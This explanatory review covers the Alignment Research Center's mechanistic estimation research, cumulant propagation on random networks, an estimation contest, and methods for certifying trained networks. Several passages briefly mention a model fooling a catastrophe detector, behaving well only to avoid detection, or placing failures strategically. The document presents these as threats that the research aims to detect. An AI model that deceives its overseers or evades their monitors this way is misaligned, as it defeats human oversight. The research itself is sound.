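As stated, the conjecture for networks is probably false for a trivial reason. If the outputs behave as intended, each is entirely negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With 2ⁿ inputs, about 37% of random networks have no such output, and so have the property. V has to accept all of these, but it is allowed to accept at most 1% of random networks. The property becomes rare again if it concerns only half of the output numbers. Its probability at n = 20 is then about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, the same as for ARC's circuits at n = 10.

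The width of the network is a more serious problem. Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem leaves a correction of order 1/n, which is about 0.004 at n = 256 if the hidden constant is 1. The probability that 256 outputs are all negative is about 10⁻⁷⁷, so a theorem with an error of 0.004 cannot establish how rare the property is. Making the outputs independent enough may require exponentially wide networks, as Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge, whereas random reversible circuits achieve this independence at polynomial size.

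### An explanation as large as the model

For a model with a trillion parameters, advice of quadratic length would have about 10²⁴ entries, which at two bytes each would fill two trillion terabytes. Advice of linear length would have about 10¹² entries and fill two terabytes, the same as the model itself. The conjecture permits either length. In a footnote, ARC says it believes that near-linear length, meaning linear except for logarithmic factors, is probably enough. This stronger claim is the one that would matter to a developer, though it also does not specify the constant factor.

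ARC restated its aim in a 2026 forum comment. The commenter was "back at ARC" and was almost certainly Christiano, who returned that year. The new version replaces the verifier with a family of estimators, written G_m(X | π), one for each computing budget m. Each uses an explanation π to estimate a quantity X, such as how often a network gives a wrong answer. If the network's weights are random, π can be empty, and ARC already has estimators for some such networks. For a trained network, π has to describe the structure that training produced.

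The hope is that a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters is enough to answer typical questions about a trillion-parameter network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice. π omits unstructured details, which the estimator works out as m increases. This bounds the length of the explanation much more tightly than the 2025 conjecture did, but it doesn't determine how large m must be to reach a given accuracy for one model.

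Nobody yet knows what such an explanation would look like. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* suggests some form of compression and gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned without a training set. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines all of AlphaZero's weights, but running it means repeating the training. The explanation might therefore be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. According to the post, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case, and continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

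An explanation could also exist without anyone being able to find it. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, and it can hide a finished program's structure from every efficient algorithm. ARC therefore plans to watch a network as it trains and record structure as it enters the weights.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano divides the plan into two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding these explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena, and he puts the chance of this at "less than 50-50". The conjecture concerns only the first bet. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete.

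### A former researcher's objections

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center until January 2025. He left because he had come to doubt its plans, and he puts their chance of full success near zero. The center credits him with a series of posts on the obstacles to those plans.

Matolcsi doubts the no-coincidence principle even in mathematics. According to the Hadamard conjecture, for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows match in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the conjecture, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple argument for it and found none. The principle commits ARC to the view that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple explanation for it.

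He worries more about facts that a network simply picks up from its data. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and its weights contain no deeper reason. An explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it could also assume that the model behaves well when asked to, it would miss a model that behaves well only to avoid detection.

According to the reply in the 2026 comment, ARC now wants to explain everything that happens inside a computation and take only facts about the data as given. Its method should also prefer simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" needs only a tiny part of the model's parameters, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method would not take it as given. The reply gives a reason for taking some facts as given and not others, but ARC has not yet tested whether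 a program can make that distinction.

Another objection is that a search for the best explanation could waste effort. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity explains both. The search could then use all its resources rediscovering physics and never reach the part of the model that deceives people. Matolcsi saw no way to direct the search. According to the comment, ARC no longer needs to choose which parts of the model to explain, because π should capture all the structure that the model has learned. ARC still has to decide which facts to learn about the data, and it hopes to learn roughly those that the model uses.

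Matolcsi also asks what happens when a model relies on other agents. People expect food in the shops because competent employees want to stock the shelves, and an explanation of an AI system's success may also need to refer to an agent's competence and goals. But "the system is competent and wants the cameras to show that the diamond is safe" applies equally to a system that guards the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras. If the system builds another AI to do the job, the same uncertainty applies to the new one. The comment concedes that ARC's methods would not guarantee the alignment of AI systems that an aligned model builds.

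## Random neural networks: a theorem about large width tested at width 256

ARC's estimators work best on networks with random weights, which have no trained structure to explain. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) prove that an algorithm can estimate the average output of such a network from its weights, with less computation than running the network on random inputs when the network is wide. The theorem applies as the width grows without limit, so they also tested the algorithm on networks up to 256 units wide.

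### Why sampling misses rare failures

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants such estimates because sampling seldom finds very rare failures. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a developer who builds a *catastrophe detector*, perhaps from several language models that investigate each output together. The detector scores catastrophic outputs 1 and all others 0, so its average score over a distribution of inputs is the probability of a catastrophe. The developer trains the model to lower this probability, while a second process searches for input distributions that raise it.

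One weakness of this scheme is that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. Another is that estimating the probability takes a lot of computation. If one input in a billion leads to a catastrophe, a million random inputs have about a 0.1% chance of including such an input, so training on those samples would almost never correct the fault.

Knowing how the model and the detector work can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. A few million samples are enough to estimate it, whereas direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. This method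 therefore requires a good reason to treat the conditions as independent.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it follows from the structure of a network instead of from sample runs. ARC has no formal definition of the term but gives an example. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and a rough calculation suggests that its average output is 0. The network is then run on 100 inputs and outputs 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. A mechanistic estimator has no basis for assuming that the other inputs behave like these 100, so it must return 100/2ⁿ.

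The average of N random outputs has an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the outputs, so 1/ε² samples bring the error down to ε²V. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that mechanistic estimators can always do as well at the same cost. For every network architecture, there should be an estimator G such that, for every setting of the weights, there is an explanation π, at most proportional in length to the list of weights, with which G meets three conditions for every ε:

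- G takes no longer than 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
- Its expected squared error is at most ε²V.
- It is mechanistic.

In ARC's first version, π could just contain the average output, and G could copy it. ARC therefore gave the network a second input, c, and now asks for the average output at a random value of c. An explanation of limited length can't contain the answers for every c.

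ARC's reasons for believing the principle resemble those for its no-coincidence conjecture. Suppose a rough calculation suggests that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. ARC argues that a difference this large can't be an accident across 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. If an interaction between gates causes it, π can be a description of that interaction. If only ten of the input bits affect the output, π can be a list of those bits, and G can run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations of them.

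Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and each program's strategies.

The principle states only that π exists. In a second version, which fits ARC's plan to record structure during training, every training algorithm has a matching "explaining" algorithm that writes π. The explaining algorithm may take about as long as training, and ARC considers doubling the total time well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. But this version bounds only the average error over the random choices made in training, so the estimate for the one model a developer deploys could still be far off. G also can't check whether π is true, so its estimate depends on the explaining algorithm having written a correct π.

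ARC reports that it has matched sampling on random networks and on a few other random problems, including random logical formulas.

### Following a distribution through the layers

Wu and colleagues study *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), the simplest kind of deep network. Each network has n inputs, L hidden layers of n units and n outputs. Each hidden or output unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, and the hidden units then apply an activation function, usually ReLU. Wu and colleagues draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and each input independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate the average of each output over the input distribution.

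Most theoretical work on wide random networks fixes the input and averages over the weights, which describes a typical network. Here the algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and has to estimate its average output over random inputs. A network with 4 hidden layers and a width of 256 has 327,680 weights.

The algorithm, *cumulant propagation*, describes the values in each layer with a few summary statistics and calculates how they change from one layer to the next. The simplest version tracks only the mean of each unit and one average variance for the whole layer:

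1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. For each unit in the next layer, add up the incoming means, each multiplied by its weight. This gives the mean of the unit's sum. For the variance, add up the squared weights and multiply by the average variance.
3. Treat the sum as normally distributed, which is reasonable because it has many small terms, and calculate the mean and variance after the activation function. In the first hidden layer, the sum has mean 0 and variance of about 2, so after ReLU the mean is 0.564 and the variance is 0.682.
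4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and return the means of the final sums.

This version ignores correlations. Two units in the same layer receive the same inputs, so their values are slightly correlated, with a typical covariance of order 1/√n, or about 0.06 at width 256. The second version of the algorithm tracks the covariance of every pair. To find the covariance after the activation function, it multiplies the old covariance by the function's average slope at each of the two units. A ReLU unit whose sum has mean 0 has slope 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its average slope is 1/2, and the covariance of two such units shrinks to a quarter of its old value. This calculation leaves out terms in the square and higher powers of the covariance, which become negligible in wide networks.

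The same shortcut doesn't work for the variance of a single unit. It would reduce a variance of 2 to 0.5, but the correct value is 0.682, and this error does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances separately, and they do something similar for higher-order statistics that involve the same unit more than once. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width.

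Covariances can also miss relationships among three or more units. Suppose X and Y are independent coin tosses with values 1 and −1, and Z is their product. Every pair is uncorrelated, but any two of the values determine the third. *Cumulants* extend the mean and covariance to larger groups. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant is the average product of three variables' deviations from their means, which is 1 for X, Y and Z. In a normal distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero, so the higher ones measure how far the values in a layer depart from a normal distribution. The general algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K.

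### Two theorems about growing width

Wu and colleagues' first theorem covers networks with a fixed number of hidden layers and fixed polynomial activation functions, as the width n grows. The tolerance ε may shrink as n grows, but it has to stay noticeable, which rules out exponentially small values. Under these conditions, the algorithm's mean squared error is O(ε²) and its running time is O(n²/ε²). Sampling has the same rate, since it needs 1/ε² runs of about n² steps each. According to the second theorem, if ε² is O(1/n²), a faster version of the algorithm takes O(n/ε²) steps, which is better than sampling by a factor of n.

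The faster version stores the roughly n³ third-order cumulants in a compressed form with about n² entries. It can update this form from layer to layer without unpacking it. The table gives orders of growth at a fixed depth.

| Highest order K | Mean squared error | Sampling time for the same error | Basic algorithm | Compressed algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n³ | n² | same |
| 2 | 1/n² | n⁴ | n³ | same |
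| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n³ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁶ | n⁵ | n⁴ |

The table shows larger gains than the theorems because K must be a whole number. To get an error slightly below 1/n³, the algorithm must move up to K = 4 and do n times as much work, while sampling needs only slightly more.

The limit on how fast ε can shrink keeps K bounded. If ε were 2⁻ⁿ, K would have to be 64 at width 256 and would keep rising with n.

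Both theorems bound the error on average over random networks. If the mean squared error is ε², up to 1% of networks could have a squared error of 100ε² or more. Sampling works on any network, and the spread of the samples usually indicates how large the error is, but a mechanistic estimate comes with no such indication.

### Tests up to width 256

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical result gives no guarantee at any particular width. The theorems also don't strictly cover ReLU, because it isn't a polynomial, though they think they could extend the proofs. They therefore tested the algorithm on random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, comparing its estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples.

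In networks of width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the compressed algorithm was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With 4 hidden layers it was about 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with 8 it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random sampling does, was at most about 10 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The error fell roughly as 1/nᴷ in the wider networks, as the theory predicts. In narrow networks, raising K sometimes made the estimates worse.

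These gains are far smaller than the exponents suggest. For K = 3, the table gives an advantage of n², which is 65,536 at width 256. With 4 hidden layers, Wu and colleagues' operation counts reduce this to about 1,000. They also conjecture that the error grows with the cube of the depth when K = 3. If the unknown constant in that conjecture is 1, this would divide the advantage by another 4³ = 64, leaving about 16. That is within the measured range, but nobody could have predicted it from the theorem.

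Wu and colleagues measured efficiency in arithmetic operations. Measured by running time, the algorithm still outperformed sampling in networks with 2 hidden layers, but it often did worse in deeper ones. They attribute this to a small share of the operations, which run slowly in unoptimised Python. Their counts also leave out repeated calculations that a better program could avoid. The reported gains therefore apply to a more efficient program that nobody has written yet, though nothing suggests that writing it would be impossible.

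The results for rare events matter more for safety. In networks with 4 hidden layers, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the value exceeds 3, so the average output became the probability of passing the test. They ran the algorithm with K = 3 and gave sampling a similar number of operations, enough for 5,695 samples.

For an event with a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, about a hundredth of 1/5,695, there is a 1% chance that the samples include it, and if they do, the estimate is 100 times too high. Always guessing zero gives a smaller mean squared error than sampling. At such probabilities, the mechanistic estimates had a relative error below 30%. They remained the best of the methods tested down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695. Below that, no method was much better than guessing zero.

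The failure rate of 10⁻¹¹ in the earlier example of a billion answers is well below this range. The event in the experiment is also very simple, since it only requires one number in a random network to exceed a threshold.

### Growing depth or shrinking tolerance

The theorems treat the depth as a constant, so they don't show how the error changes as a network gets deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, divided by the variance of a single output, is at most

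c_K · (L/n)ᴷ,

where c_K depends only on K. Their measurements on networks with up to 12 hidden layers roughly fit this formula. Since N samples give an error of 1/N in the same units, each value can be converted into an equivalent number of samples. The table assumes K = 3, a width of 256 and c_K = 1.

| Hidden layers | (L/n)³ | Samples with the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | about 262,000 |
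| 8 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 33,000 |
| 32 | 0.002 | 512 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 17 |

A network with 100 hidden layers would have to be 6,400 units wide for the formula to give the same error as it does for 4 layers at width 256. The number of operations in the compressed version also grows with the square of the depth. By Wu and colleagues' counts for K = 3, the compressed version stops saving operations at about 27 layers when the width is 256. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on depth.

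If the depth grows in proportion to the width, L/n stays the same and the conjectured error doesn't shrink. ARC lists this case as an open problem. Wu and colleagues believe that a mechanistic algorithm whose error doesn't grow with depth is possible, but they haven't found one.

Another open case fixes the network and lets ε shrink towards zero. This is closer to what a developer wants, because a deployed network has one width and the developer can only apply more computation to it. Sampling can reach any accuracy with enough samples. Cumulant propagation has to raise K instead, and nobody knows how fast c_K grows. Suppose, for illustration, that c_K is K!, the product of the whole numbers up to K. For 4 hidden layers of width 16, the bound is 0.25 at K = 1 and falls to about 0.09 at K = 3 and K = 4, but it rises to 0.18 by K = 6, so more computation beyond K = 4 would make the guarantee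 worse.

A theorem about growing width can't settle either of these cases, although all three describe the same kind of network.

### A contest at fixed sizes

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd turned the problem into a contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge. According to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, its own methods "break down as the depth grows", and it hopes that contestants will find better ones. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average values in its last layer. According to AIcrowd, the program may use any method, including sampling, within a fixed number of operations per network.

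The organisers changed the size of the networks between rounds. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) give these sizes and budgets. The last two rows are calculated from those figures.

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width n | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers L | 8 | 32 | 16 |
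| Operations allowed per network | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Ordinary samples this pays for | about 65,000 | about 65,000 | about 65,500 |
| L/n | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/64 |

The budget allows almost the same number of ordinary samples in every round, so the rounds mainly test how the performance of the alternatives to sampling depends on the network's shape. If Wu and colleagues' conjecture is right, Phase 1 should be the hardest round for cumulant propagation. Phase 2's networks have the same ratio of depth to width as the networks with 4 hidden layers in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

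Phase 1 offered $50,000 in prizes and Phase 2 offers $100,000, including $50,000 for the best score and $20,000 for the algorithm that most advances ARC's research. The deadline for Phase 2 was 17 October 2026. Two web searches found no organisers' page naming the winners of either phase.

The participant jamesrahenry, who placed 133rd of 311, reports in *predicting a network without running* that the most successful methods in Phase 1 were considerably refined forms of sampling. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so only the direction of the input needs sampling. Several teams used a carefully spaced set of 66,048 directions. One team calculated that the standard method based on formulas would have placed about fifth even if every approximation in it were exact.

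In jamesrahenry's comparison, formulas beat sampling up to about 24 layers at width 64 and up to more than 48 layers at width 1,024. The two methods were almost equal at the size used in Phase 1. If these measurements hold up, formulas should have a clear advantage in Phase 2. However, the measurements come from one contestant's programs, and a better version of either method would change the depth at which sampling overtakes formulas.

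Phase 1 had 50 public networks, so a program could in principle store their answers. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the entrant marius_binner (2026) asked whether contestants could tune their programs to these networks. Someone, apparently an organiser, replied that the evaluation also includes 50 private ones. For the final ranking in Phase 2, AIcrowd plans to run each team's chosen program on new networks that no contestant has seen.

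### What training changes

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because the low-order cumulants matter most, but training can change this. For example, training might produce a unit that responds only when ten particular units in the layer below are active together, where those ten depend on each other in a way that doesn't show up in any smaller group, as with the three coins. The relevant cumulant is one of about 3 × 10¹⁷ ten-way cumulants among 256 units. An algorithm can't track all of them, so it needs a way to find the ones that matter.

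Wu and colleagues used mechanistic estimates to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16. At each step, they used the weights to estimate the average difference between the two networks' outputs, then adjusted the student to reduce it. This worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation. One possible reason is that the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random once training begins. Another is that the sampling errors in ordinary training differ from step to step and tend to cancel out, whereas the errors in a formula can push the student in the same direction every time.

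ARC compares its plan for trained networks to a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, which is the base case. The inductive step would be an algorithm that gives the estimator "advice" about which high-order cumulants to track and updates this advice after each training step. The updates would have to keep small errors from building up over a long training run.

The advice might describe a more structured distribution of weights, chosen so that the trained weights look like a random draw from it. The estimator could then treat whatever the description leaves out as random. The Alignment Research Center doesn't think this works quite as stated. For example, a network might first apply a one-way function to its own weights, and the estimator would then need a description of the function's output instead of the weights.

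The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that good mechanistic estimates for the most capable models should let it catch deceptive alignment during training, even in a model that behaves well on every training input. So far, its work on trained networks concerns a much simpler case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even there, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. In 2025 it reported a different approach, which approximates the network by a polynomial and supplies the coefficients as advice. The estimate is then an infinite sum, which ARC could approximate by brute force in the time allowed only if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

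## Guarantees proved for one trained network

Researchers can also prove results about a single trained network without letting any quantity grow. They can test it on random inputs, verify how it behaves near a given input, bound its average error by compressing it, or build a proof from an account of how its parts work. Each method gives a number for that network, but the number often describes a property much narrower than safety.

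### Counting clean trials

Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs. The probability that N independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). When pN is 3, this bound is just under 5%. A tester who sees no failures in N trials can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. For a million trials without a failure, the limit is 3 × 10⁻⁶. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/N. If one of the million trials fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7 × 10⁻⁶.

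This works for a network of any size, because the tester only has to run it. The number of trials needed depends on how low the limit has to be. A service that handles a billion prompts a day could still fail 3,000 times a day after a million clean trials. To lower the limit to one failure a day, testers would need three billion clean trials, which is as many prompts as the service handles in three days.

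The limit also depends on the graders and the prompts. If graders overlook half of all failures, the limit doubles. If users send some prompts up to ten times as often as the testers did, it could be ten times as high. If attackers send prompts that the testers would almost never have drawn, as they may, the trials give no useful limit. A limit on the average failure rate doesn't restrict which prompts the failures occur on, which matters if a model can place them strategically.

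### Adding noise to an input

Image classifiers often make mistakes when someone changes an image too slightly for a person to notice. A *robustness certificate* rules out such mistakes within a stated distance of one input. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard form of *randomised smoothing*, one method for producing these certificates. It replaces the classifier's prediction with the class that the network returns most often over many noisy copies of the input. Each copy has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ added to every coordinate.

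Suppose the winning class gets a share p of the votes over all possible noise, with p above 1/2. Then the vote comes out the same for every change to the input of length less than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a normal variable falls with probability p. Moving the input by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the boundary of the winning class is a flat surface at right angles to the move, and its share of the vote falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This stays above 1/2 as long as r is below the certified distance.

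Nobody can compute p exactly, so the user estimates it by sampling. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same class. With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.99993, and the certified distance is about 1.9. In an image with 150,528 colour values, this covers changing any three of them from one extreme to the other, or changing all of them by about 1.25 brightness steps out of 255. The certified distance grows slowly with more sampling. If all copies still got the same class, a distance of 2.5 would take 24 million copies, and a distance of 3 about 7 billion.

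The certificate covers the vote, not the original network, and only around one image. It also requires inputs to which a little noise can be added. This works for pixels but not for words, because there are no intermediate values between words such as "safe" and "unsafe".

### Checking every input in a region

An exact verifier covers every input in a region rather than a sample. It either proves that none of them violates a property or finds one that does. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output of 1.5 minus their sum. The verifier has to prove that the output is always positive. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so a crude calculation that bounds them separately allows an output as low as −0.5. The verifier therefore splits the region at x = 0. In each half, one unit is always 0 and the other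 is at most 1, so the output is at least 0.5, which completes the proof.

In this method, called *branch and bound*, the verifier calculates limits on the output and splits any region where the limits are too loose. In the worst case, each ReLU unit doubles the number of regions, so a network with 300 ReLU units could require 2³⁰⁰ regions, or about 10⁹⁰.

Real networks can be much easier to verify than that. An annual competition tests verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 main benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. One benchmark uses ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 units each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a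 collision. When researchers first tried to verify properties of these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case.

The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main benchmarks. Five of those benchmarks illustrate the range of its results.

| Network | Parameters | Cases settled |
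|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft advisories | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Two classifiers for CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| A classifier for TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but it has less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The 18 properties for VGG-16 cover changes ranging from a single pixel to every pixel, and the time limits averaged 20 minutes.

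The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but they contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and the benchmark's designers had removed the cases that a simple method could prove. Another tool, ACT, claimed to prove all 200 transformer cases. The designers had also removed most cases with known counterexamples, so this benchmark is unlikely to expose a false claim of proof.

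Developers can make verification easier by training for it, but this tends to reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that one classifier of CIFAR-10 images, which have ten classes, is right on 83.54% of test images. α,β-CROWN could certify that it stays right on 66.04% of test images when every colour value may change by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures for another network of the same design are 57.19% and 35.49%.

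These figures are hard to compare because the verifier sometimes ran out of time. A wider network has a lower certified accuracy at 2/255, 60.28%, but the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on 14.33% of the images, compared with 6.58% for the narrower network. If all the unsettled images were safe, the wider network would be more robust, at 74.61% against 72.62%. Across six networks and 60,000 images, the timed-out attempts alone used about 35 days of computing.

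A proof of this kind is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from the winner. They recorded none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

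Rounding leaves a smaller gap between the proof and the deployed network. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after every operation, so an input very close to the boundary of a property can satisfy it in one calculation and violate it in the other. For borderline inputs, the 2026 rules specify the software that runs the network, which makes the verdicts repeatable, though they still depend on that software.

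### Compressing a language model

A *generalisation bound* limits how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. Older bounds grew with the number of parameters and were vacuous for large networks. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes how Zhou and colleagues in 2019 based their bound on the length of a compressed model instead. A model that still performs well after compression into a short code should generalise well.

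Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, state the basic theorem. Suppose a loss lies between 0 and Δ, and the n training examples are independent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of a model h on new data is at most

training loss + Δ · √((L(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where L(h) is the length of the model's code in bits.

For a single model chosen before anyone sees the data, the chance that the training loss is below the expected loss by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²/Δ²). But training chooses the model after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for every model at once. The proof therefore divides the allowed failure probability δ among all models and gives a model with an L-bit code the share δ·2⁻ᴸ. The shares add up to at most δ if no code is the beginning of another. Setting e^(−2nt²/Δ²) equal to a model's share and solving for t gives the formula.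 A model with a shorter code gets a larger share and therefore a tighter bound.

For language models, an example in this theorem would be a whole document, because the words within a document aren't independent. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for such models, with up to nearly a billion parameters, but they had to compress the models so severely that they wrote poor text. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents. This gave them far more data points, so they could compress less, and they reached non-vacuous bounds for models with as many as 70 billion parameters (LLaMA2-70B).

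Qiu and colleagues use a later bound on the average loss per token:

training loss + C·ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C.

V is the number of different tokens, Σ measures how much the loss varies, and C is essentially L(h)·ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens. The bound applies to a slightly smoothed version of the model, because an unsmoothed model can have an arbitrarily large loss on a token to which it assigns near-zero probability.

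The next table assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, a common ratio, and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It also uses invented values for the training loss (3) and Σ (1). A model with a loss of 3 is as uncertain, on average, as one choosing evenly among about 20 (e³) tokens.

| Code length per parameter | C | Bound on the loss | Equivalent number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 1.11 | 17.5 | Vacuous |
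| 16 bits | 0.55 | 10.80 | 49,000 |
| 4 bits | 0.14 | 5.4 | 221 |
| 1 bit | 0.035 | 3.8 | 46 |

Bounds computed from the weights at their usual 16-bit precision guarantee almost no improvement on guessing evenly among all tokens, which gives a loss of 10.82. The previous best bounds came from rounding each weight to 4 bits. Qiu and colleagues get close to 1 bit per parameter by describing how a model was trained instead of listing its weights.

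In their method, a *student* model proposes batches of text, using random numbers that anyone can regenerate. A *teacher* model, trained on real data, picks one of the batches, and the student trains on it. The list of picks encodes the student, so anyone with the list can rebuild the student without the teacher. When the two models nearly agree, almost any batch will do, and recording a pick takes few bits. Qiu and colleagues report that the number of bits per parameter falls as models grow, so the bound tightens with model size when the amount of data grows in proportion.

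Calculating the code's length takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training, and the code itself doesn't need to be written out. Writing it out could be impossible, since a pick that takes 100 bits to encode would require the student to propose about 10³⁰ batches. The bound covers only the student, so a developer who wants to use it has to deploy the student rather than the teacher.

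An ordinary test on fresh data gives a much tighter limit than a generalisation bound when deciding whether to deploy a model. With a million independent test documents, the measured error rate is within about 0.12 percentage points of the true rate at 95% confidence, regardless of the model's size. Generalisation bounds are mainly useful for explaining why success in training carries over to new text. They limit the average loss on text like the training data, but a model can predict such text well and still give dangerous answers.

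### Proofs built from an explanation

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on a network's accuracy using an account of how the network works. The networks are small transformers with one attention layer, trained to output the largest of K numbers. Running such a network on every input always proves its accuracy, but the number of runs grows quickly with K. For numbers between 0 and 63, it takes 64⁴ runs (about 17 million) when K is four and about 10¹⁸ when K is ten.

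A simplified network with invented values shows how understanding a network shortens the proof. Suppose the network gives each number a score, attends to it in proportion to e^score, and copies what it attends to into the output. Understanding this network means knowing that larger numbers get higher scores, so it attends mostly to the largest one.

1. The verifier reads the 64 scores and finds that each is at least 5 higher than the one below. With four numbers, the largest therefore gets at least 1/(1 + 3e⁻⁵), or 98.0%, of the attention.
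2. It reads the 64×64 table of how copying one number affects the score of each possible answer. Copying the largest number favours the right answer over any other by at least 10 points. Copying another number counts against it by at most 100.
3. The right answer wins by at least 0.980·10 − 0.020·100, or 7.8 points, so the network is right on every input.

The verifier has checked about 4,200 values instead of 17 million inputs. These values are also enough to prove that the network is correct on all 10¹⁸ lists of ten numbers, with a margin of 3.7 points. For lists of 20, the guaranteed margin is −2.5 points, so the proof fails, though the network may still be correct.

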